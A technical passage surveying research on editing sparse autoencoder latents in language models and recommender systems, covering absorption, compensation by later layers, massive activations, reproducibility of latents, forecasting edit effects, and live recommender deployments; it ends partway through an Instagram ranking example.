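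Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, several hundred of them, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the main latent did not activate at all and one other latent clearly took its place. Spelling is a convenient test because every word has a known first letter. There are no comparable labels for a concept like deception, so an operator could ablate a latent that looks right and never learn which cases it missed.

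One SAE latent can also combine concepts that an operator would want to keep apart. Peng and colleagues describe a small SAE in which a single latent was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. Ablating that latent to remove one of these concepts would presumably affect the others.

### What the SAE leaves out

When an edit keeps the reconstruction error, part of the target concept can remain in that error, as in the toy example. Engels and colleagues found that much of the error is linearly predictable from the original activation, according to the summary in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026). The error is therefore not just random noise, and some of its structure could be information that later layers use.

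Information left over after an ablation makes the ablation less effective. It causes side effects only indirectly, when an operator responds by editing more latents or making the edits stronger.

### Compensation by later layers

Even a complete edit at one layer may have less effect than expected because later layers respond to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model and factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer directly raised the score of the model's preferred next token. Then they replaced the output of one attention layer (which moves information between tokens) with its output from other prompts, and measured the remaining layers again.

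In their examples, one later attention layer contributed more after the edit. When they disrupted layer 18, for instance, layer 20 partly made up for the loss. Some of the late layers that normally lower the preferred token's score also lowered it less. Suppose the disrupted layer had been adding 5 points to the score. If the later attention layer adds 2 points more than usual and the late layers subtract 1 point less, the score falls by only 2. This small drop would make the disrupted layer look unimportant, even though it contributed 5 points in the intact model.

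When researchers edited whole attention layers in a language model, the model repaired part of the damage on average. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have taught it to cope with damage. The result does not show how strongly a model compensates for one missing latent, but it is a reason for caution when an ablation changes little, because the model may have compensated.

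Compensation could also cause side effects, since a layer that takes over another function may perform its usual one differently. The examples are somewhat reassuring, because attention layers other than the one that compensated hardly changed their contributions to the preferred token.

### Doses outside the natural range

Large edits worsen the problems caused by overlap, and they can do damage even when the directions do not overlap. Many language models, including the one that McGrath and colleagues studied, rescale the activation before each layer reads it, dividing it by a measure of its length. Suppose an activation has length 10 and an edit adds a vector of length 20 at right angles to it. The new length is $\sqrt{10^2 + 20^2} \approx 22.4$. The original information is all still there, but after rescaling it reaches the next layer at 45% of its former strength.

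This mechanism would damage all abilities at once, whatever the latent's label. That fits the two most puzzling results above. Anthropic found the same safe range for 29 different latents, and O'Brien and colleagues found lower benchmark accuracy whether they steered towards refusal or philosophy. Neither group tested this explanation directly. Adding random directions of the same length would show how much of the loss comes from the size of the edit alone.

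Later layers may also respond unpredictably to activations unlike any in their training. Anthropic suggested that steering may put a model into states that are "ungrammatical" for that model. One alternative Anthropic listed was to multiply a latent's existing value, which leaves inactive latents at zero.

The two studies differ on whether a latent can be steered without much damage to the model's other abilities. Anthropic found steering strengths that changed Claude's answers on bias and politics with little loss of general knowledge. In Phi-3 Mini, the text mostly didn't change until the clamp exceeded 10, but a clamp of 10 had already lowered the model's MMLU score by 10 points. No setting of that latent changes refusals substantially and leaves everything else alone. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier is unsure whether a prompt is harmful. This would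 protect most ordinary prompts, but steering would do just as much damage on the prompts where it is used.

### Why good reconstruction is a poor guide

An SAE's reconstruction score may not predict how well its latents work as controls, and Delisle and Tan show one reason why. In many language models, a few entries of the activation have enormous values at a few tokens. These massive activations help direct the model's attention and can be mostly independent of what the text is about. They can be so large that a single direction accounts for nearly all the variation in a layer's activations.

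An SAE that reproduces this one direction well gets an excellent score whatever it does with the rest. If the dominant direction holds a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{error reported} \approx (1 - w) \times \text{error on everything else}$$

With $w = 0.99$, an SAE that misses 30% of the variance outside that share has a total error of only 0.3%. Delisle and Tan found a more extreme case in Qwen-2.5-7B, where their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant share. Editing the latents cannot affect any concept that lies in that missing third.

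Massive activations also distort the usual way of finding important latents, which is to ablate each one and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Delisle and Tan ranked latents this way and looked for the top 50 in a second SAE that differed only in its random starting point and the order of its training data. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 had no match. This made them less reproducible than latents picked at random, of which only 19 to 27 in 50 would have had no match.

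Their explanation is that a TopK SAE can build the dominant direction in infinitely many ways. Suppose the activation is $(10, 0)$, where the first number is the component along the dominant direction. One latent with direction $(1, 0)$ and a value of 10 could produce it. So could two latents with directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$ and a value of 6.25 each, because their second components cancel. Ablating the first of these two leaves $(5, -3.75)$, so the model receives a large spurious signal of −3.75 in a direction where the activation was zero.

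That spurious signal causes most of the damage. When Delisle and Tan restored the dominant direction and removed only the rest of each top latent's contribution, they still saw 88–100% of the average loss in the four models tested. A large ablation effect can therefore come from breaking a cancellation inside the SAE rather than from the model's use of a concept the latent represents.

An L1 penalty discourages such pairs, because their values add up to 12.5 instead of 10. Adding such a penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2 raised the share of top latents with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction or sparsity. Delisle and Tan also removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, which raised the share to at least 73% in every affected model. For an existing SAE, dropping latents from the ranking if they partly aligned with the dominant direction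 worked about as well.

They then tested whether the corrected rankings led to better control. They selected five latents from each top 50 and edited them to try to make the model switch between "is" and "are". An edit succeeded only if it switched the verb when its values came from a sentence with a different subject, and left the verb unchanged when they came from a sentence where only another noun differed.

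| Model | Original ranking | Aligned latents left out | Dominant direction removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64–65% | 64–65% | 64–65% |

The correction helped in all three affected models, but most edits still failed. Making the top latents reproducible was much easier than making them useful for control. After the correction, at least 73% of them had a match, even in Qwen-2.5-7B.

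Gemma-2-2B was largely free of the problem to begin with, because its dominant direction holds a smaller share of the variance. Many of the best-controlled editing experiments, including the word-matching test of Hoang and colleagues, used Gemma 2 models, so massive activations are unlikely to explain their results. Massive activations are a greater concern for anyone who repeats such an experiment on Qwen or Pythia and chooses latents by ablation effect alone.

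### Do different SAEs find the same latents?

An SAE's latents depend partly on its random starting weights, so a latent labelled "refusal" may not appear in another SAE trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in these starting weights. They paired each latent with a counterpart in the other SAE and counted the two as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the 131,000 latents were shared. Across nine SAEs trained on a smaller model, about 35% of latents appeared in just one.

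Latents with readable labels did not always reappear in the second SAE. For example, one latent was accurately described as representing abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but it had no real counterpart there. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

Peng and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. Their theory assumes that every activation is a sparse sum drawn from one fixed set of "atomic" features. It then predicts that an SAE too small to hold them all will recover the most common ones first, and that larger SAEs will keep these and add rarer ones. In the formal result, an SAE with $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ if

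$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where the features are numbered from most to least common, $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ is active and $C$ is a constant. A feature must be common compared with the total of everything the SAE has no room for.

They tested this with SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on two models that turn a text into a single vector for search and similar tasks. About 70% of the decoder directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in each of the five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text also shared many directions.

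| Study | SAEs compared | Latents matched |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Different seeds, 131,000 latents, Llama 3 8B | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Different seeds, 33,000 latents, Pythia-160M | 42% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | 50 million against 500 million training activations, Gemma-2-2B | 29% |
| Peng and colleagues | 4,096 latents against every larger size, embedding models | 69–73% |
| Peng and colleagues | Different training texts, 16,384 latents, embedding models | 26–59% |

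These figures conflict less than they seem to. Paulo and Belrose used a stricter test, requiring encoder directions to match as well. More importantly, 70% of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, which would be only about 2% of the latents in an SAE with 131,000. SAEs trained with different seeds can therefore share a core set of latents at every size, even if most latents in a large SAE depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose likewise found less agreement between larger SAEs, and the latents that all their SAEs shared tended to be active more often.

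The seed-dependent latents may also matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that most latents reappeared in either nearly all of the other SAEs or almost none. Removing a set of stable latents harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio because unstable latents are active less often. The unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Although they did not reappear individually, together they covered much the same region of activation space in each SAE.

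Across all latents, Delisle and Tan also found a weak tendency for important ones to be more stable. But the most important latents, which make up only about 1% of an SAE, were the least stable. An operator therefore has reason to prefer latents that reappear in other SAEs, and to be suspicious of one that has a very large ablation effect but reappears in no other SAE.

The theory of Peng and colleagues also suggests a way to avoid splitting. It predicts that a general latent lost in a medium-sized SAE should return in a large enough one, and they saw this with words that begin with "a". The best general latent responded to 96% of the "ab" words in the smallest SAE, 24% in one with 2,048 latents and 95% in the largest. The dip disappeared when they let more latents be active at once in the smaller SAEs, so too strict a limit on active latents may cause much of the splitting. Chanin and colleagues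 had found more absorption in wider SAEs, but they compared only two widths in Gemma, while Peng and colleagues allowed more active latents as the SAEs grew.

Whether this helps with control is still unknown. Peng and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover the same latents, but did not ablate or steer any of them. They used embedding models that produce one vector per text, whereas most edits to language models act on the residual stream at each token. They name testing the residual stream as a natural next step. Even if every SAE finds a latent, it could still overlap with others, or later layers could compensate when it is edited. For now, an operator can repeat an important edit with the matching latent from a second SAE, and treat a side effect that appears with only one SAE's latent as a product of that SAE.

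## Can the effect of an edit be predicted before it is made?

Researchers found most of the side effects in language models by making an edit and then looking for damage. For some recommenders, a short calculation gives the exact effect of an edit in advance. For language models, forecasts of a small edit's effect on the next token are good, but they become less accurate as the edit grows or the text gets longer.

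### Recommenders that allow an exact forecast

Suppose that a recommender scores item $i$ by the dot product of the item's vector $v_i$ with a user vector $u$, and that the SAE sits on $u$. If latent $j$ has the activation value $a$ and the reconstruction error stays in place, ablating the latent changes $u$ to $u - a\,d_j$. The item's new score is

$$s_i' = v_i \cdot (u - a\,d_j) = s_i - a\,(v_i \cdot d_j)$$

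This formula is exact. One unit of the latent adds $v_i \cdot d_j$ points to the item's score. The table shows an example with $a = 2$.

| Item | Score before | $v_i \cdot d_j$ | Change | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 1.4 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 2.3 |
| C | 1.8 | −0.2 | +0.4 | 2.2 |

Item A drops from first to last. Item C gains because the latent had been holding its score down.

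Clamping the latent to $c$ changes each score by $(c - a)(v_i \cdot d_j)$, so an operator can also calculate which value of $c$ gives a particular ranking. As the latent falls from 2, item B overtakes A at about 1.29, and C overtakes A at 0.8. C overtakes B only at about −0.33, so putting C first requires a negative clamp rather than ablation. If the operator edits several latents, the changes to each score add up.

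A service could compute $v_i \cdot d_j$ once for each item in the catalogue and reuse the results for every user, because only $a$ differs between users. Sorting the items by this product also shows what the latent promotes. If war films filled the top of the list for a "Western" latent, the operator would know the label was wrong before editing anyone's recommendations.

### Where the formula fails

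The dot-product formula holds only if the edit changes a single latent's contribution and the scores depend linearly on the edited vector. An edit in an earlier layer breaks the second condition. Klenitskiy and colleagues edited the first of three layers, so two more layers transformed the edit before it reached the scores. The formula therefore could not have shown that the Western latent in their BERT4Rec model was mislabelled.

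A TopK SAE can break the first condition. If the operator ablates a latent before the SAE chooses its $k$ largest values, another latent replaces it. Suppose the replacement has a value of 1, and its product with the item's vector is 1.0 for item A and zero for the other two. A's score is then 2.4 instead of 1.4, which puts A back in first place. The operator can still forecast the effect exactly by calculating the new selection in advance and adding up the contributions of every latent that changed. PopSteer shifts latents before the TopK step, so a forecast of its effect has to include this calculation.

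The reconstruction error $e$ can also change the result. If the edited reconstruction replaces the user vector without the error, each item's score also loses $v_i \cdot e$. With $v_i \cdot e = 0.5$ for item B and zero for the others, B would fall to 1.8, below C. Keeping the error avoids this problem, and *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) keeps it when editing latents in an image model.

### Local forecasts in language models

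An SAE in a language model usually has many layers after it, with attention, rescaling and other nonlinear steps. Researchers can still estimate the effect of a small edit from the slope of the output, as Marks and colleagues did to find the latents that affected their classifier. Let $F(h)$ be an output of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and let $\nabla F(h)$ be its gradient at the current activation $h$. Then ablation changes the output by approximately

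$$F(h - a\,d) - F(h) \approx -a\,\big(d \cdot \nabla F(h)\big)$$

This is the recommender formula with the item's vector replaced by the gradient. Unlike an item's vector, which is the same for every user and every dose, the gradient depends on the prompt and changes as the edit is applied.

For example, suppose the rest of the model outputs $\max(0, x - 1)$, where $x$ is the latent's value. At $x = 3$, the output is 2 and the slope is 1. The forecast for lowering the latent to 1.5 is a drop of 1.5, which is correct. The forecast for ablation is a drop of 3, but the output falls by only 2 because it cannot go below zero. At $x = 0.5$, the slope is zero, so the forecast for clamping the latent to 3 is no change, although the output would rise from 0 to 2. When the output varies smoothly, the forecast's error grows roughly with the square of the edit's size.

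Guo and colleagues tested gradient forecasts in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. Among ablations that had any effect on the right answer's log-probability, the forecasts gave the correct sign in 91–97% of cases, against at most 35% for the regression on latents' activity. They also steered the models by adding multiples of decoder directions. For small additions, the median ratio of measured to forecast effect was 1.00 in all four models. When the addition matched the latent's highest observed activation, the sign was still correct for nearly all latents. At five times that size, the measured effect differed from the forecast by more than half for most latents. Gradient forecasts therefore suit ablation better than strong steering, and many steering experiments use additions around this size or larger.

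The forecasts also helped with choosing latents. The gradient identified the latent with the strongest steering effect in 16 of 28 groups of candidates, compared with 3 for an importance score based on observed activity. One backward pass gives the gradient for a prompt, and with it a forecast for every latent.

### Why a whole reply is harder to forecast

Guo and colleagues measured the probability of a fixed answer. For a longer fixed text, small errors can accumulate because the text's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If the forecast log-probability of each token is off by 0.02 in the same direction, the total is off by 2 after 100 tokens, and the forecast probability is wrong by a factor of about seven.

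When a model generates its own text, each token becomes part of its input, so errors also affect later tokens. If an edit has a 1% chance of changing each token, the chance that at least one of the first 100 tokens differs is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. After the first different token, the model is continuing a text for which nobody has computed a gradient. The edit usually applies to each new token as well, and its effect there depends on the new text.

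A dot-product recommender scores the whole catalogue from one user vector, so an operator could forecast an ablation's effect on its recommendations without generating a sequence of outputs. For a language model, an operator could forecast whether an ablation makes a refusal more likely to start, but would have to generate replies to find out whether the model goes on to refuse.

### Forecasting how much the output changes

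A gradient forecast covers one chosen output. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, instead forecast how far an edit shifts the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For a small change $\delta$ to the activation,

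$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} G\,\delta$$

The matrix $G$ comes from Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive a probability distribution is to small changes. Ablation makes $\delta = -a\,d$, so the forecast is $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2\, d^{\top} G\, d$.

The forecast also equals half the variance of the changes in the tokens' scores, with each token weighted by its probability. If the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and an edit raises the score of one of them by 0.2, the variance is $0.25 \times 0.2^2 = 0.01$, so the forecast KL divergence is 0.005. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the same change in score would give a forecast of about 0.0002. An edit can therefore change scores substantially and still have little effect when one token has nearly all the probability.

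Picozzi ablated 57 latents, one at a time, in a TopK SAE at layer 12 of Pythia-410M, for a total of 303 ablations on texts not used to choose the latents. The forecast's rank correlation with the measured KL divergence was 0.997, compared with 0.896 for the latent's activation value alone. The activation value does well because ablating a strongly active latent makes a large edit, and the forecast itself contains $a^2$. Adding $G$ still clearly improved the correlation, with a 95% interval of 0.069 to 0.136 for the difference. Rank correlation tests only the order of the effects, but a separate test compared their size using very small edits to 11 models, and the measured change was 0.95 to 1.22 times the forecast.

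This forecast estimates the size of the change, but not whether the change matches the latent's label. Ablating a "science fiction" latent could remove spaceships from a story or spoil its grammar, and the KL divergence could be the same in either case. The formula also squares the edit, so it gives the same value for raising a latent by 2 as for lowering it by 2. An operator could use the forecast to rule out edits that would disturb the output too much, but would need another test to check whether the rest work as intended.

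Picozzi forecast selectivity more closely with a ratio that divides the square of the gradient forecast for a chosen set of tokens by the forecast for the whole distribution. A high ratio means that the ablation should affect those tokens strongly and others little. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.935 with the share of the probability change that fell on the chosen tokens, compared with 0.506 for the gradient forecast alone. The gradient forecast was better at predicting the size of the effect on those tokens, with a correlation of 0.987 against 0.525 for the ratio. Picozzi picked the tokens from separate texts, so the test does not show that a list based on a latent's label would work as well.

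These forecasts also become less accurate for larger edits. Across 11 models, Picozzi forecast how many times more a plain gradient edit would disturb the output than an edit designed to disturb it as little as possible. The measured ratio averaged 92% of the forecast for the smallest edits, but only 76% for edits with ten times the intended effect.

### Reading a latent's effect from the weights

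The methods above need a prompt, because the gradient and $G$ depend on the current activation. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, make predictions from the weights alone. Like Arad and colleagues, they list the tokens that a latent's decoder direction favours most. For one latent in Gemma-2-9B, the list includes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Ablating this latent on a text where it is active should therefore change the scores of words about cold.

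A latent counts as "semantic" here if its top tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of latents pass in the two Gemma 2 models tested and about a fifth in Llama-3.1-8B. Looser thresholds raise the Gemma shares to about half. In Llama, almost no latents pass in the earliest layers, but more than half do in the last. This makes sense because less computation remains near the output, so the last layers are closer to the dot-product case.

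To test the lists, Liu and Deng sampled up to 100 semantic latents in each of 16 layers, eight in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama. They ablated each latent where it was most active in a sample text and measured the change in the score of the latent's top token. As a control, they ablated a non-semantic latent from the same layer that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction within 5% of the same length. Ablating the semantic latent changed the score more in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

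The control is imperfect because the researchers matched only the length of the direction, and the size of an ablation also depends on the activation value. They tested each semantic latent where it was most active, but the control only had to be active there, so the semantic edits were probably larger. The measured token also came from the semantic latent's list, and there was no reason to expect the control to affect it. The test supports the idea that the lists identify tokens a latent affects, but the size of the gap is weaker evidence of how specific the effect is. The researchers measured absolute changes, so the result also doesn't show how often ablation lowered the score as predicted.

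Many latents have no readable list of tokens because their main effect is inside the model. Liu and Deng also multiply the decoder direction by the weights of the next attention layer to predict whether the latent changes what a token attends to or how much attention it receives from other tokens. Ablating latents predicted to strongly affect what a token attends to changed that attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as ablating controls, depending on the layer and model. For attention received from later tokens, the ratio was 9 to 37. These controls also matched the length of the direction, but not the size of the edit. An operator could use these predictions to spot a latent that affects how the model routes information even though its label suggests a simple topic.

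### Screening latents for side effects

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether statistics that take little compute can identify latents that steer with few side effects. Duan steered with 300 latents in each of four models rather than ablating them, adding each latent's decoder direction once ($\alpha = 1$) at the final token of short Wikipedia passages, including passages where the latent was inactive.

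One measure, stability, captures whether the edit has the same kind of effect on different texts. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in all the next-token scores on text $i$, and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is its average over $N$ texts, then

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\cos\!\big(\Delta\ell_i,\, \overline{\Delta\ell}\big)\right|$$

A value of 1 means every change lies along the same line. In the dot-product recommender, the value would always be 1, because ablating a latent changes the scores in proportion to the same list of products for every user. Because the measure uses the absolute value, a latent that promotes a word on one text and suppresses it on another can still have a value of 1. Duan also reported a signed version, which penalises such reversals.

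The other measure, collateral, counts how many latents in a later layer change by more than 0.05 and divides this by the size of the change in the output:

$$\tilde{C} = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \#\{j : |\Delta u_{ij}| > 0.05\}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|\Delta\ell_i\|}$$

Here $\Delta u_{ij}$ is the change in later latent $j$ on text $i$, counted over a fixed panel of frequently active latents. The count includes both intended and unwanted changes because the study did not use labels to separate them.

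Duan fitted a regression to some of the latents and used it to forecast the results for the rest. The predictors included how often a latent is active, which other latents are active with it, how strongly its decoder direction directly affects the token scores, and "crowding", the average overlap between its decoder direction and those of its nearest neighbours. The table gives the rank correlations between forecast and measurement for a regression without activation strength. These correlations use signed stability and the collateral count before it is divided by the size of the effect.

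| Model | Stability | Collateral count | Strongest single predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Crowding, for collateral (0.47) |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | Direct effect on token scores, for collateral (0.39) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Length of the encoder direction, for stability (0.35) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Direct effect on token scores, for collateral (0.46) |

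The regression beat forecasts from frequency or activation strength alone in all four models when Duan averaged over eight measures. The result for crowding in GPT-2 fits the earlier explanation that overlapping directions spread an edit's effects. But no single predictor was best everywhere, so an operator would have to measure side effects for a sample of latents in each new model before forecasting them for the rest.

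Duan then used the forecasts to choose latents. The regression ranked latents held out of its training data. On new texts, Duan compared 25 to 32 latents predicted to be clean with the same number predicted to be messy. Higher stability and lower collateral are better.

| Model | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral per unit of effect, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
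| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.682 / 0.707 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

Screening improved both stability and collateral in GPT-2, only stability in Pythia, and only collateral in Gemma and Llama. The collateral result in GPT-2 was not significant under the stricter of two corrections for multiple tests. Collateral improved by about 26% in Llama but only 4% in Gemma. In Gemma, the latents predicted to be clean also had slightly larger effects, which lowers collateral per unit of effect.

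In the two larger models, even the latents predicted to be clean had a stability of only about 0.2, meaning that the same edit changed the token scores in very different ways on different texts. In Gemma, the signed version of this measure was below 0.1. An operator who chose the best latents from this ranking would not get an edit with a consistent effect.

The dose was also very small. Duan reports the average KL divergence after the edit for three models, and it was 0.007 or less in each, so the next-token probabilities barely moved. The forecasts are therefore about the side effects of edits too weak to control much. When the dose was doubled in GPT-2, the advantage in stability remained but the advantage in collateral was no longer significant, which suggests that a ranking made at one dose may not hold at another.

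Ablation might give different results again, because its size varies from text to text. Crowding could still matter, because both edits move the activation along the same line. Testing this would require measuring stability and collateral after ablations.

### Forecasting later latents, or just running the edit

Duan predicted how many later latents an edit would disturb. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tried to predict which ones and by how much. The usual method takes the slope of each latent's value at the next layer and assumes that the same latents stay active. This assumption usually fails with TopK SAEs. In five pairs of public SAEs on small Pythia models, ablating one latent changed which latents the next layer's SAE selected in 74–89% of cases. When the selection changed, latents that entered or left the selection accounted for most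 of the total change.

A latent just below the TopK cutoff has a value of zero, but if a small edit raises its encoder score slightly past the cutoff, its value jumps to about the cutoff. Li therefore forecast every latent's encoder score and then applied the TopK rule again. On one Pythia-70M pair, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than forecasting no change. The advantage disappeared when Li ablated all 16 active latents together, with an error of 0.670, compared with 0.631 for the usual method.

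Running the TopK rule again improved the forecast of the latents but worsened the forecast of behaviour. Li put the forecast values back into the model and compared its preference for the correct verb form with its preference after the real ablation. The average error was 0.285 with the rule run again and 0.146 without, while forecasting no change gave 0.237. The rerun did worse because Li's test kept the old reconstruction error. When latents enter and leave the TopK set, their combined change is larger than the real change in the activation, and a change in the reconstruction error normally cancels the excess. The test covered only one task and one pair of SAEs, but it shows that an accurate list of affected latents can still lead to a poor forecast of what the model will do.

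An operator may not need a forecast. Li timed 48 edits at one position on a fast graphics processor. Recomputing the next layer for all the edits took 2.93 milliseconds, while forecasting their effects took 10.3. Running a few candidate edits on a sample of prompts gives exact results for those prompts, and the operator can also generate full replies and check them against the label. Forecasts save more work when there are thousands of latents to choose from, because the operator can use a single gradient to rank them all and then test only a short list.

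## What has been shown on models in live use?

Testing an edit on sample prompts or recorded histories shows its effect on those inputs, but a live service also has other ranking stages, regular retraining and users who react to what they see. Claims about "deployed" models often don't cover these conditions, because "deployed" has at least three meanings.

No known case is a clear example of a lasting live edit, in which a company changes a latent in the model behind an ordinary service and keeps the change running. Only such an edit would show whether control keeps working in normal operation. In a laboratory study, researchers edit a model that the public also uses, but only they see the edited output. In a public demonstration, anyone can try the edited model, but users know that it is an experiment.

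| Case | Setting | Edit to SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| "Toxic persona" experiments on GPT-4o | Laboratory | Raised and lowered |
| Audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Laboratory, before release | Inhibited |
| Golden Gate Claude | Public demonstration, 24 hours | Raised |
| Goodfire's interface for Llama 3 | Public demonstration, now deprecated | Raised or lowered by users |
| Original AI-research safeguard in Claude Fable 5 | Ordinary service, replaced within two days | Unknown |
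| Recombee's compressed item vectors | Ordinary service, in a trial | None |
| Article groups at The Telegraph | Newsroom tool | None |

### Live recommenders that use SAEs

All published experiments that edit a recommender's latents appear to be offline evaluations, mostly on public datasets. A company may have tried such an edit on its users without publishing the result. Spišák and colleagues, some of whom work at Recombee, which runs recommenders for other businesses, have so far only proposed a "control panel" of labelled latents. With it, a user could raise "love story" for an evening, or an editor could promote David Lynch's films to people who had never watched one.

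Recombee has used an SAE on live traffic for another purpose, to compress the vectors that describe roughly 100 million items in a media company's catalogue (Kasalický, Spišák and colleagues, 2025, *The Future is Sparse*). The SAE converted each 768-number vector into 4,096 latents, only 32 of them nonzero, which take a twelfth of the storage. In an online test with about 8.5 million users per version, the click-through rate with the compressed vectors was 1.35% lower than with the full vectors and 1.52% higher than with a rival method that compressed them to the same size.

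Recombee matched items directly by their latents, so the trial shows that a live service can run on an SAE's latents with little loss of clicks. It gives no evidence about control, because nobody edited a latent. Editing this SAE would need extra care, because it keeps the 32 values that are largest in magnitude, whether positive or negative. Ablating a latent with a negative value would move the item's vector towards that latent's direction.

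The Telegraph, a British newspaper, uses a similar SAE to track its readers' interests. In *Segment-Aware Analytics for Real-Time Editorial Support in Media Groups*, Spišák, Alves and colleagues trained the SAE on vectors for more than 100,000 articles, giving more weight to articles with many recent readers. They assign each article to its five most active latents, and a language model names each resulting group from its articles' headlines and other details. Dashboards show editors which groups are gaining readers. One group, about changes of Formula 1 drivers, appeared suddenly and stayed popular for several hours, while another, about Labour's tax and welfare policies, was stable for longer.

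Editors can respond by promoting or commissioning different articles, so the SAE can influence what people read, but only through their decisions. Nobody changes a latent inside the recommender. The pipeline, including SAE training, runs every fifteen minutes. That suits a news dashboard, but an edit tied to one numbered latent would need a new check after every run. The developers also report that topics split into fragments and that the names are inconsistent, which matters more for editing a latent than for reading a chart.

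Recent work at Amazon also reads latents without editing them. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026) labels the latents in users' vectors so that a company can type a description, such as "keen gardeners", and find users who match it. They tested this on synthetic and public data and left the recommender unchanged.

### What offline tests leave out

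Large services choose items in stages. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process for Instagram's main feed. Retrieval and early ranking narrow the choice to a few hundred posts, and late-stage ranking orders those by a score that is mainly a weighted sum of predictions, such as the chance that the viewer will like or share the post. After an ablation in the model behind one prediction, the other predictions could still keep unwanted posts high in the ranking.

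The stages before ranking also limit what an edit to the ranking model can achieve. If retrieval supplies 100 films and 95 of them are science fiction, any list of ten must contain at least five science-fiction films, however well the ablation works. Rules applied after ranking could also put back films that the ablation had moved down.

Users' reactions become training data. People mostly watch what a service shows them, so hiding science fiction would leave less of it in the next training set, and the retrained model might recommend even less of it. The effect could continue after the operator removed the edit. An offline test replays choices that people made from unedited lists, so it cannot measure this effect.

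Retraining can also make an SAE out of date. If a recommender scores items by dot products, rotating every user and item vector in the same way leaves all the scores unchanged:

$$(Ru)\cdot(Rv) = u\cdot v$$

Here $R$ is the rotation, $u$ is a user's vector and $v$ is an item's. A recommender retrained from a new random start could make nearly the same recommendations with its vectors pointing in quite different directions. Ablating the old SAE's "science fiction" direction might then affect unrelated films, and the problem would not show up in the unedited recommender's nDCG. Training a new SAE may not restore the same latent, because many latents depend on the SAE's random starting weights.

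Computing the edit is probably a smaller problem. With the reconstruction error kept, editing one ReLU latent in a 64-number activation takes about 128 multiplications, 64 to find the latent's value and 64 to scale its decoder direction. A TopK SAE with 2,048 latents needs about 131,000, because the operator must score every latent to find which ones are active, but that is still little work for a modern processor. Kasalický and colleagues trained their SAE in about 100 seconds on one graphics processor. Rechecking the labels and side effects after each retraining would probably take more work than the computation.

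### A gain that faded on Instagram

Chen and colleagues report a live case, without an SAE, in which a benefit measured at launch later disappeared. They added this term to the score that fills the top of the feed:

$$\Delta = \hat{t}\,\sigma(\hat{t} - b)$$

Here $\hat{t}$ is the number of seconds the model predicts the viewer will spend on a post, and $b$ is the average time people spend on it. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the model predicts 10 seconds, the term is 9.9 for a post that people usually view for 5 seconds, and 0.07 for one they usually view for 15. The term therefore favours posts that are likely to interest this viewer more than they interest most people.

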